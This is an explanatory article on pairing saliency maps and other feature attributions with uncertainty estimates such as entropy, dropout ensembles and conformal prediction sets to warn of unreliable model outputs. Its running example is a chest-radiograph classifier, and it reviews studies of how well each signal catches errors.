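# Using explanations and uncertainty estimates together to warn of unreliable AI outputs in safety-critical decisions

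## What the warning has to catch, and what each signal can tell

Machine-learning models advise people on decisions where a mistake can injure someone, such as reading a medical image or steering a car. Every such model is sometimes wrong, and many of its wrong outputs look just like its right ones. A warning can draw on two research fields. Uncertainty quantification estimates how unsure a model is about an output. Explainable AI tries to show how the model arrived at the output, often by marking the parts of the input that counted most. The fields developed largely separately, and few researchers worked on using them together until about 2021.

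### A radiologist and a flagged image

A radiologist might read a chest radiograph with advice from a classifier trained on another hospital's images. The classifier flags pneumonia with a probability of 0.90 and overlays a heatmap that is brightest at the base of the right lung. The radiologist has to decide whether to report pneumonia.

The heatmap is a *saliency map*, which is a *feature attribution* for an image. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. On a radiograph, the features are pixels or regions. Grad-CAM, a common attribution method for medical images, takes the coarse grid of features that a network computes shortly before its output and weights each feature by its effect on the output score. LIME, another method, alters the input many times and fits a simple linear model to how the output changes.

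The 0.90 expresses *predictive uncertainty*, or how unsure the model is about one output. An interval or a set can also express this. The 0.90 can be read as a 90% chance of being correct only if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that about 90% of all its outputs with 90% confidence are correct. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, warns that the raw probabilities of typical models are unreliable because the models are poorly calibrated. The screen could show a *prediction set* instead of one probability. This is a list of candidate answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95 times in 100. A list of pneumonia, collapsed lung and fluid expresses more uncertainty than a list with pneumonia alone.

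A model can be unsure for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as blur from a patient moving or a shadow that experts would disagree about, and more training data of the same kind does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more or better data could supply, as when the training set held few images like the current one. The extreme case is an *out-of-distribution input*, which is unlike any of the training data, such as a child's radiograph given to a model trained only on images of adults.

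The heatmap or the probability becomes a *safety signal* only when it is used to warn the radiologist, at the moment of decision, that this particular output may be unreliable, and is meant to change what happens next. Suppose the hospital requires a second reader for any flag with a probability below 0.70. A signal that crosses such a threshold and calls for a response is an *alert*. One response is *deferral*, in which the software withholds its answer and hands the case to a person or a fallback system. The software might also draw an *uncertainty attribution*, which marks the parts of the image that make the model unsure rather than the parts that made it answer "pneumonia".

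How the radiologist uses this information depends on their *decision strategy*. Some readers apply a cut-off to the number, some match the image to a pattern they have seen hundreds of times, and others weigh pneumonia against the alternatives or order another view. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The hardest obstacle is the *confident error*, a wrong output to which the model assigns low uncertainty.

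Wrong flags can be very common. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two image networks on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on images from that center, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false positives, depending on the network and site. Some of the false positives at NIH were probably correct, because the labels there came from written reports and are noisy, but panels of radiologists had labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images. The errors also varied by site. One network caught 42.4% of the NIH cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) but 0.8% of the Stanford cases. It still ranked Stanford images with edema above those without it reasonably well, so the problem was that the alarm threshold that suited NIH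 was wrong for Stanford.

### Four kinds of unreliable output

Such errors have different causes, and a signal that rises for one cause may not change for another. The causes fall roughly into four kinds.

| Unreliable output | In the radiologist's case | Predictive uncertainty | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | A shadow that could be pneumonia or collapsed lung | Should rise (aleatoric) | May show where the ambiguity lies |
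| Unfamiliar input | A child's image, after training on adults | Should rise (epistemic) | May move or become unstable |
| Confident error from a visible shortcut | The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner | Stays low | Should light up the tag |
| Confident error with no visible cue | The model relies on image processing, or misreads the lung | Stays low | Can look the same as for a correct output |

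For ambiguous inputs, the warning can come mostly from predictive uncertainty. A calibrated model gives the doubtful shadow a probability near 0.55 and is right in about 55 of 100 such cases, with no need for a heatmap. A map can still help by showing where the doubt lies. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025) describes a variant of Grad-CAM for children's chest X-rays that adds a second map showing how uncertain the explanation is. The uncertain regions tended to lie along the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where anatomical boundaries are hard to see. High uncertainty appeared in critical regions for 83% of the false positives and 12% of the true positives. The gap is large, but it comes from a single test set with a single cut-off, and about one false positive in six did not show high uncertainty in those regions.

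Unfamiliar inputs should raise epistemic uncertainty, but this isn't guaranteed, since a classifier will compute a probability for any image. Prediction sets are mathematically guaranteed to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, but Cresswell notes that this holds only when the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means roughly that it could have come from the same pool. A child's radiograph doesn't meet this condition if the method was calibrated on adults. When the uncertainty estimate misses such a difference, the result is a confident error.

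Attributions do change when the hospital changes, at least when measured across many images. For one of the two networks in the study by Chapagai and colleagues, heatmaps concentrated less on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi. For the other network, the shifts went in both directions. Someone monitoring thousands of images could use these shifts to notice that the population has changed. They would not help a radiologist with a single image, because their direction depended on the finding and the network and did not separate reliable decisions from unreliable ones.

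A shortcut is a cue that only happens to correlate with the label. Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability and uncertainty*, describe two well-known examples. A skin-lesion model was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers were more common in the training images of malignant lesions. A pneumonia model did worse at hospitals other than those it was trained on, partly because it had learned to use signs of a portable X-ray machine, which hospitals use for their sickest inpatients. Uncertainty estimates are of little use against such errors. Because rulers were associated with malignancy in the training data, seeing one makes the model more confident. A saliency map, however, could highlight the ruler.

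*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a controlled test of whether explanations reveal that a network relies on a spurious signal. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the hand radiographs of all the pre-puberty children in a data set and trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm that the network depended on the tag, they added it to clean images from other age classes and required that more than 85% of the answers switch to "pre-puberty". They then measured how visually similar the network's saliency maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity index counts 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the bone-age images, so the maps did find the tag.

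The maps also wrongly suggested reliance on the tag. On tagged images, the maps of a second network that did not use the tag still resembled the tag-only map, with similarity scores from 0.46 to 0.61. When the researchers looked only at images without the tag, as an engineer unaware of the tag might, the maps gave no conclusive sign that anything was wrong with the network that relied on it.

The radiologist has one advantage over that engineer, because if a tag drove this output, the tag is in this image and the map can highlight it. Saliency maps are therefore most likely to help at the moment of decision when the error comes from a visible shortcut. But the radiologist must still recognise the bright corner as a fault, even though a sound model can produce one too. When Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for use, heatmaps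 did not lead participants to reject the faulty ones, even when the researchers had named the possible shortcuts beforehand. Participants were judging whole models rather than single outputs, so the result bears only indirectly on the radiologist's problem.

Some shortcuts are hard to detect with attribution maps. When the researchers in the same experiments blurred the backgrounds of one class of images, all the attribution methods did poorly at showing that the network relied on the blur. Similar cues occur naturally in hospital images. The study of the pneumonia model showed that a network could identify the hospital system an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy, using subtle differences in how each system acquires and processes its images. No particular region of the radiograph holds that information, so a bright spot on the map can't show that the network is using it.

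A model can also consistently identify the relevant feature and still misinterpret it, as Salvi and colleagues acknowledge, although they favour combining the two signals. The chest radiograph study by Chapagai and colleagues suggests that this is the usual case. They scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. For one network, the chest typically received 1.55 to 1.67 times the share that an even spread would have given it, whether the flag was right or wrong. A strong response to something inside the chest makes the network confident in a false positive, and its response to real disease is also inside the chest.

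For many image networks there is a mathematical reason to expect the map and the confidence to fail together. If the network averages its last grid of features and passes the averages through a linear layer, the map on which Grad-CAM rests obeys

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

where $M_c(u,v)$ is the map's value for finding $c$ at position $(u,v)$, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, $z_c$ is the raw score behind the probability and $b_c$ is a constant. Adding up the map gives back the score. The map spreads the same evidence over the image and is not a second measurement of the decision. It does contain one thing that the score lacks, which is where the evidence lies, but in this study location had little to do with correctness. The second network, a vision transformer, has no such averaging step, and its maps were no better at picking out errors.

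The model's own confidence was modestly good at detecting wrong flags, with an area under the curve (the chance that a right flag scores above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) of 0.61 to 0.69. The results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the chest score to a confidence-based detector fitted before deployment. They cover only one way of summarising a map, and the researchers acknowledge that other properties, such as disagreement between attribution methods, might do better.

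Uncertainty can catch an error when the model's evidence is weak or conflicting, and an attribution can catch one when the evidence comes from a place a person can see is wrong. Neither catches an error when the evidence is strong and comes from a plausible place. Kshirsagar's overview of the field, *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, rates such silent failures as more dangerous than abstentions. The remedies lie mostly outside the two signals: thresholds re-tuned on labelled cases from the new hospital, and readers who do not take a tidy heatmap as confirmation.

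### Why each signal misleads on its own

An attribution method produces a map for every output, even one that is close to a guess. LIME, for example, explains the model's top answer but ignores how unsure the model was about it. Cresswell argues that explaining a highly uncertain prediction can convey false confidence and lead people to rely on it. The radiologist's heatmap could be equally bright over the right lung whether the model's probability was 0.51 or 0.99, because display software commonly stretches the colours to fill the scale.

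The explanation is also uncertain. LIME's ranking of features depends on random noise in its sampling and on the number of samples, so two runs on the same image can rank different features highest. Results also differ between methods. In the chest radiograph study, LIME's chest scores for the convolutional network correlated only weakly with those of the other two methods, at 0.063 to 0.454. A single map shows none of this variation, and Salvi and colleagues worry that users take such maps for objective and precise measurements. Kshirsagar distinguishes a plausible explanation, which fits an expert's intuition, from a faithful one, which reflects the model's computation. A plausible but unfaithful map may reassure a clinician when the model is relying on a shortcut.

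An uncertainty score has a different defect: it does not indicate what to check. If the radiologist's screen had shown 0.55, that score could have had several causes, each needing a different response. The exposure might be blurred, in which case the image should be repeated. The image might show an implant of a kind missing from the training set, in which case the model's output is of little use and a colleague's opinion is more useful. Or the shadow might be one that no plain radiograph can settle, in which case the patient needs a CT scan.

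Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty narrows down the causes but does not show where in the image they lie, and there is no agreed rule for how users should act on the distinction. Prediction sets do not solve the problem either because, as Cresswell observes, it is harder to explain why a model listed several answers, some of them incompatible, than to explain its single best answer.

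### From two fields to one

*Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability* (Seuss, 2021) calls for a combined output that gives an answer, a degree of certainty and a reason for the doubt. In one example, an emotion classifier gives "sad" only 30% because something covers the person's mouth, and adds that with the mouth uncovered it would have answered "happy" with 80%. Seuss called explainable AI and uncertainty quantification two sides of the same coin. Little work joined them at the time, but Seuss's description of them as "never combined and jointly explored" was too strong. *Concerning Uncertainty*, a later survey (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026), lists five papers from 2021 alone that join the two in some way, including a Bayesian version of LIME and a saliency map weighted by the model's certainty.

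The Oxford thesis *On the role of explainability and uncertainty in ensuring safety of AI* (2022) addresses this problem for safety assurance using Bayesian neural networks, which replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution. One such network represents many slightly different networks, each of which may yield a different explanation for the same output. The thesis condenses these explanations into one "covering" explanation and gives the probability that it would also explain the output of a network drawn at random.

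By 2025, researchers in clinical informatics were making the same argument. In a position paper, Salvi and colleagues propose computing a saliency map many times, either with small disturbances to the input (for aleatoric uncertainty) or with random parts of the network switched off (for epistemic uncertainty), and treating instability as a reason for caution. A system might then decline to answer when the map changes too much between runs, even if the model's confidence is high.

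Two small demonstrations support the proposal. On heart recordings with simulated motion artefacts, a score of map repeatability averaged 0.846 for correct classifications and 0.463 for wrong ones. On a test set of 394 brain scans, the maps from 20 randomised runs had an average correlation with the standard map of 0.76 for correct outputs and 0.54 for wrong ones. The averages differ clearly, but the repeatability scores of the misclassified heart recordings varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.288), so many wrong outputs must have had stable maps. The paper also does not report how much map stability adds to the model's own probability. A second signal is worth having only if it adds to that probability, and the chest score failed that test.

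Löfström and colleagues searched two scholarly databases in April 2025 and, after screening, analysed 46 papers (their own tallies waver between 46 and 47). They left out preprints, so the picture lags behind a fast-moving field. They sort the work by the job that uncertainty does in an explanation:

- It can be a message in itself. The radiologist sees the flag together with a statement of how sure the model is.
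- It can qualify or constrain an explanation. The software fades the heatmap where the attribution is uncertain, or gives more weight to the features about which the model is surer.
- It can test an explanation's reliability. The software recomputes the heatmap under small changes and reports whether it stayed the same.

The boundaries between these uses are loose, and the survey's conclusion lists better training data in place of the qualified explanation. Only the first use directly concerns whether the output is right. A wrong answer can come with a perfectly stable heatmap, so the third use provides a safety signal only if instability correlates with error in that setting.

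The survey is critical of how explanations are evaluated. Most of the papers judge them indirectly, by the model's accuracy or by the explanation's stability under disturbance, and the survey warns that high accuracy may reflect a good model rather than a good explanation. Few studies involve users. Those that do come mainly from healthcare and human-computer interaction, and they often ask experts whether an explanation agrees with domain knowledge. This is a weak test for a warning, since most of the heatmaps over the false positives from Stanford and Hanoi would have passed it.

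## Measuring predictive uncertainty for a single output

The 0.90 on the radiologist's screen comes from the network's last step, usually a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The calculation doesn't check whether the training set included anything like the current image. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn against reading softmax outputs as the model's confidence. In their sketch of a two-class problem, a point far from the training data gets a probability of 1 because the fitted curve keeps rising beyond the data and softmax turns any large score into a probability close to 1.

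A better measure of uncertainty needs extra information. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles get this information by running several slightly different networks on the same image. Split conformal prediction gets it from labelled cases not used in training.

### Predictive entropy

The simplest score is one minus the top probability, which is 0.10 for the radiologist's image. Predictive entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

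$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of answer $c$. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. For two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit at 0.5, about 0.47 at 0.90 and about 0.08 at 0.99. With four answers it can reach 2 bits.

When there are only two possible answers, entropy and the top probability rank cases identically. With more than two, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.6 and collapsed lung 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it instead splits the 0.4 equally between collapsed lung and fluid, the entropy is 1.37 bits. Entropy takes very little computation, but any faults in the probabilities carry over to it.

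### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times with different units off, and average the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, so each pass behaves roughly like a draw from the range of networks that the training data leave plausible. If the passes give very different answers, the training data leave the correct output uncertain.

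The method works without retraining on any network that already has dropout, but it makes each prediction slower. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a language model for clinical text. One ordinary pass took 32 milliseconds, ten dropout passes took 60 and fifty took 299, while memory use stayed at 0.43 gigabytes. The result also depends on the share of units switched off, which the engineer chooses. In the same study, raising that share improved calibration but made the score worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

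A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained neural networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks by default. Each starts from different random weights and sees the training data in a different order, and the ensemble averages their predicted probabilities. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, as is common with other kinds of model, made the results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases.

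An ensemble requires several times as much training and storage as a single model. The five-member ensemble that Hossain and colleagues measured needed 2.85 gigabytes but took only 31 milliseconds, presumably because its members ran in parallel.

Both methods produce several probability lists for one image, and the entropy of their average splits exactly into two parts:

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i) + I$$

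Here $p_i$ is the list from member $i$ (or dropout pass $i$) and $M$ is the number of members. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected member entropy, the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions, which researchers use to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information, which is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge.

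Three cases with two possible answers show what the split can and can't do.

| Probability of pneumonia from each member | Total (bits) | Expected member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half give 0.99, half give 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All give 0.99, and the patient has no pneumonia | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The total is 1 bit both when every member is undecided and when confident members contradict each other. The mutual information separates these cases.

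When every member of an ensemble gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, both parts of the uncertainty estimate are close to zero. No formula applied to these outputs can reveal such a confident error, because a correct case with the same outputs gets the same score. Five networks trained on the same radiographs can easily agree on a wrong answer, because they can all learn the same shortcut, such as relying on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

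### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a prediction set that contains the correct answer at a guaranteed rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give the standard procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a hospital wants lists that contain the true finding 90% of the time, and it has 99 labelled radiographs that the network did not train on, each with one correct finding.

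1. For each of the 99, compute a score of one minus the probability that the network gave to the true finding. A high score means a bad miss.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $\alpha$ is the accepted miss rate. Here that is $100 \times 0.9$, so the hospital takes the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new radiograph, list every finding whose own score would be 0.80 or less, which means every finding with a probability of at least 0.20.

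If the network gives pneumonia 0.55, collapsed lung 0.30, fluid 0.10 and a normal chest 0.05, the list is pneumonia and collapsed lung.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new patient comes from the same pool as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. In the first 90 places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the true finding is on the list. The argument doesn't depend on how good the network is, so even a useless network gets 90% coverage, though its lists will be too long or too random to help anyone. The method takes very little computation, and the main burden is obtaining labelled cases.

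The method also works for continuous quantities such as a tumour's volume, for which it produces an interval. The score is then the size of the error divided by an uncertainty estimate, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so any particular set of 99 cases will give somewhat higher or lower coverage. According to a formula that Angelopoulos and Bates quote, the true coverage with 99 cases has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so one hospital could easily end up with 87% and another with 93%. With 1,000 cases, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%.

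The coverage guarantee also averages over patients, which is the more serious limitation for a warning about a single output. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. Lists that always contain the truth for A and never for B have 90% coverage but are worthless for anyone in B. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts a proof that, for continuous data, any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every individual input without assumptions about the data must produce intervals with infinite expected length.

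Medical data show milder versions of groups A and B. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) finds that forecasts of Alzheimer's progression have too much coverage for the well-predicted majority and too little for high-risk patients, such as carriers of the APOE4 gene variant. The two errors cancel, so the overall rate looks right. The paper's correction restores coverage for nearly all the high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that calibrating more locally, around each individual patient, often gives sets that are much larger and that vary with the random split of the data.

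### What makes an uncertainty score useful

A score can be good at ranking outputs or at stating how often they are right, and the two need different measures.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which was 0.61 to 0.69 for the chest radiograph classifiers. An AUROC of 1 would mean perfect separation of right from wrong outputs.

The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the software withholds more of the most uncertain outputs. Coverage is the share of outputs that the software lets through (the word has a different meaning for prediction sets), and risk is the error rate among them. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong. If the software withholds the 30 most uncertain and these include 15 of the errors, coverage is 70% and risk falls from 20% to about 7%. The area under the curve summarises the results across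 all cut-offs, and a smaller area is better. Some researchers instead plot accuracy against the share withheld, so a larger area is better.

Expected calibration error measures the stated level. It sorts outputs into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ outputs fall in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence. A bin with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.75 contributes a gap of 0.15, weighted by its size.

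A method can greatly improve calibration without improving the ranking. Hossain and colleagues tested several methods on medical exam questions, using a language model trained on biomedical text. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one fitted number, cut the calibration error from 0.255 to 0.081 but barely changed the area under the risk-coverage curve, from 0.376 to 0.375 (a lower area means better ranking). Their own combination of dropout and temperature scaling cut the calibration error to 0.023 but raised the area slightly, to 0.392. Ensembles ranked better on a separate set of questions about research abstracts, with areas of 0.345 to 0.363, compared with 0.371 to 0.394 for single models.

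The choice of measure depends on how the score will be used. A hospital that sends the most doubtful tenth of its images to a second reader only needs the score to rank images well, but if it sends every flag scored below 0.70, it also needs about 70% of the flags scored 0.70 to be correct.

### Tests under changed conditions

van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, tested dropout on a task with real time pressure. In this form of prostate radiotherapy, staff scan the patient before each session and adapt the treatment plan while the patient lies in position. A network outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum, and a clinician corrects the outlines. The researchers trained and tuned the network on 151 magnetic resonance scans from 26 patients and tested it on 65 scans from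 10 others, with 50 dropout passes per image.

They first tested whether high entropy identifies wrongly labelled pixels. At least 70% of these pixels had an entropy above 0.10, while at least 97% of correctly labelled ones had 0.05 or less. The difference is clear, but up to 30% of the wrong pixels had an entropy of 0.10 or less. Correct pixels also far outnumber wrong ones, so even 3% of the correct pixels can produce many false warnings. The highest values lay along the organ borders, where a clinician would look anyway.

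The study also split the pixels at an entropy threshold and compared the outlines in each group with an expert's. Agreement was much better among the low-entropy pixels, and the gap widened as the threshold rose from 0.30 to 0.36. Part of that widening is probably an artefact, because the researchers computed entropy for one organ at a time, as $-p \log p$. With natural logarithms, which fit the reported values, this exceeds 0.35 only when $p$ is between about 0.26 and 0.49. A pixel with less than a 50% probability of being bladder usually gets another label, so the high-entropy group can contain few correct bladder pixels, regardless of how well entropy indicates errors.

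In the second test, the researchers ran the network on unfamiliar scans from 10 healthy volunteers, taken with a different type of sequence that changes the image contrast. The overlap between the network's outline of the prostate and the expert's fell from 85.7% to 64.6%, where 100% is perfect. The average mutual information of each scan separated all the volunteers' scans from all the patients' scans. The result is encouraging but narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. It covers one kind of unfamiliar scan, and the volunteers also differed from the patients in anatomy and bladder fullness.

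Ranking can stay reliable under much larger changes. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes tests on everyday photographs with increasing artificial corruption. Accuracy fell below 25% at the strongest level, yet the AUROC for telling right from wrong outputs stayed almost constant. But when three in four outputs are wrong, even a good ranking leaves many errors among those that the software accepts, so the outputs are still not safe to use.

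The stated level is more fragile. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports on prediction sets for business data that span the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage was between 83.6% and 99.9% on validation data from before the pandemic, close to the 90% target, but ranged from 12% to 100% on later data. Continually adjusting the sets restored average coverage but made them much less informative.

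Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, shows how such a failure can look to a user. He trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on 400 patients from a hospital in India and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%. The logistic regression model gave every Boston patient a single answer, which looks like certainty, but was right for only 23.7% of them. The same share had the disease, so the model may have called everyone ill. Another model returned an empty set for about half the patients, which software could treat as an alarm. The test was extreme because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from India, so it gives little evidence of how often such failures happen.

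These results fit the earlier finding on edema, where the ranking also proved more reliable than the alarm threshold. Because the data and methods differ, the pattern is only suggestive.

### Whether the two parts can be separated

The entropy split is exact as arithmetic. The dispute is over whether its parts measure what their names promise.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, explain why it is hard to measure the uncertainty of a single prediction. They define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the probabilities a model has learned and those that govern the new cases. Nobody can measure that gap without labelled examples of the new cases. A model could learn the patterns of its training hospital perfectly and still be wrong at another, and an ensemble of such models would show no disagreement. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty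 is also unreliable, because it comes from the same learned probabilities, and nobody knows how well they reflect the ambiguity of cases at the new hospital.

The radiotherapy study is some evidence on the other side, since mutual information did pick out the unfamiliar scans. But total entropy also rose on those scans, and the study doesn't show how much separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped. A detector can also be useful without measuring only epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters more when the two kinds are supposed to trigger different responses, such as repeating the scan for one and calling a colleague for the other.

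Detavernier and De Bock compared scores on 14 small public data sets by first withholding the outputs that each score rated least reliable. Epistemic uncertainty should have been high in a harder version with 50 training cases and a fifth of the training values corrupted, but mutual information beat expected member entropy on only five of the 14 data sets. This is only a rough check, because many of the errors may have been due to ambiguous data.

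Robustness quantification measures how much epistemic uncertainty a prediction could withstand before it changes, rather than estimating how much there is. *Robustness quantification* (2025) presents it as a method for small or shifted training sets. The method gradually distorts the learned probabilities until the predicted answer changes. The output's robustness is the size of the smallest distortion that changes the answer.

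In the simplest version, the distortion replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the model's distribution with the worst possible alternative. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the joint probabilities of the two leading answers, where a joint probability is the chance of seeing that answer together with these exact inputs. The worst alternative puts all its weight on the runner-up, which catches up when $\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\Delta$. The robustness is therefore

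$$r = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

Joint probabilities make the score sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to one of two answers. If the combination of inputs occurs in 1 of 100 patients, $\Delta$ is 0.0098. If it occurs in 1 of 10,000, $\Delta$ is 0.000098, so the robustness is about a hundred times lower even though the model's confidence is still 0.99.

This simple version performed poorly in the comparison. A second version, which distorts the model's internal parameters instead, did better. For a naive Bayes classifier (which treats the inputs as independent within each class), it was the best of eight scores on six of the 14 data sets under normal conditions and on nine under hard conditions. One of the large gains came with a tree-based model that predicted which students would pass mathematics, where accuracy averaged over all rates of withholding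 was 0.962 for robustness, 0.938 for mutual information and 0.777 for the top probability.

Combining the approaches has limited benefit. An earlier paper, *Robustness and uncertainty* by Detavernier and De Bock (2025), found neither approach clearly better and averaged their rankings. On a breast cancer data set, the averaged ranking scored 0.9978, against 0.9968 for entropy and 0.9961 for robustness. In the later experiments with the tree-based model, one score received all the weight on 12 of the 14 data sets, so combining the scores mostly meant choosing one. The method also needs a model of how inputs and answers occur together, and it was tested only on inputs with a limited number of possible values. The researchers hope to extend it to images, but it can't yet score the radiologist's classifier.

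### Language models

A generative language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter works much like a classifier's output. Probabilities for free text are harder to interpret. The probability of one diagnosis may be split among "pneumonia", "a lung infection" and "signs of pneumonia", so a low probability for any one of them may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the diagnosis. Users of commercial models may also lack access to these probabilities.

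One way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model the same question many times with some randomness and count how often the most common answer appears. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. Both methods resemble an ensemble, but the samples all come from one model, so they can easily agree on the same mistake. The user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

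Hossain and colleagues compared sampled agreement with stated confidence on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but did not test its token probabilities. On yes/no/maybe questions about medical research abstracts, agreement between samples had a calibration error of 0.445, and 36% of the outputs were confident errors on questions that the researchers classed as high-severity. Semantic entropy was hardly better. With stated confidence, the calibration error was 0.167 and 11% of the outputs were confident errors of this kind. Calibration also improved on two sets of exam questions, but the rate of confident, severe errors stayed about the same (26.0% against 26.5% on one set, 12.5% against 11.5% on the other). These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and may not hold for much larger ones.

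They also tested language models that choose among given answers rather than write text, and changed the conditions by training on one medical exam and testing on another. With one of these models, confident errors on high-severity questions rose from 5.6% to 21.3%. Dropout with temperature scaling cut the rate to 0.2%, but mostly by leaving only 2.6% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 or more, and barely half of those were correct.

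The confidence score did not reflect some errors. When the researchers altered a number, such as a laboratory value or a vital sign, in each of 300 exam questions, the chosen answer changed in 14% of cases, while average confidence changed by 0.001.

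## Turning a saliency map into a warning

A saliency map may reveal a shortcut that leaves the model's uncertainty low. But a map consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and an alert needs one number to compare with a threshold. Most attempts to produce that number come from work on self-driving cars and robots, where nobody has time to study a saliency map before acting.

### How attribution methods work

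Attribution methods measure a feature's contribution in different ways, but *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that several gradient-based methods are closely related and, under certain conditions, equivalent.

A gradient map measures how fast the output score changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. It needs only one backward pass through the network, but it is often speckled because gradients can differ sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their gradient maps.

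Gradients also miss features whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a score $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with a feature $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input:

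$$A_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

where $x'$ is the baseline and $A_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole difference in score. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline. The choice of baseline matters, because a pixel that equals its baseline value always gets zero. With a black baseline, the dark pocket of air that reveals a collapsed lung would get little credit.

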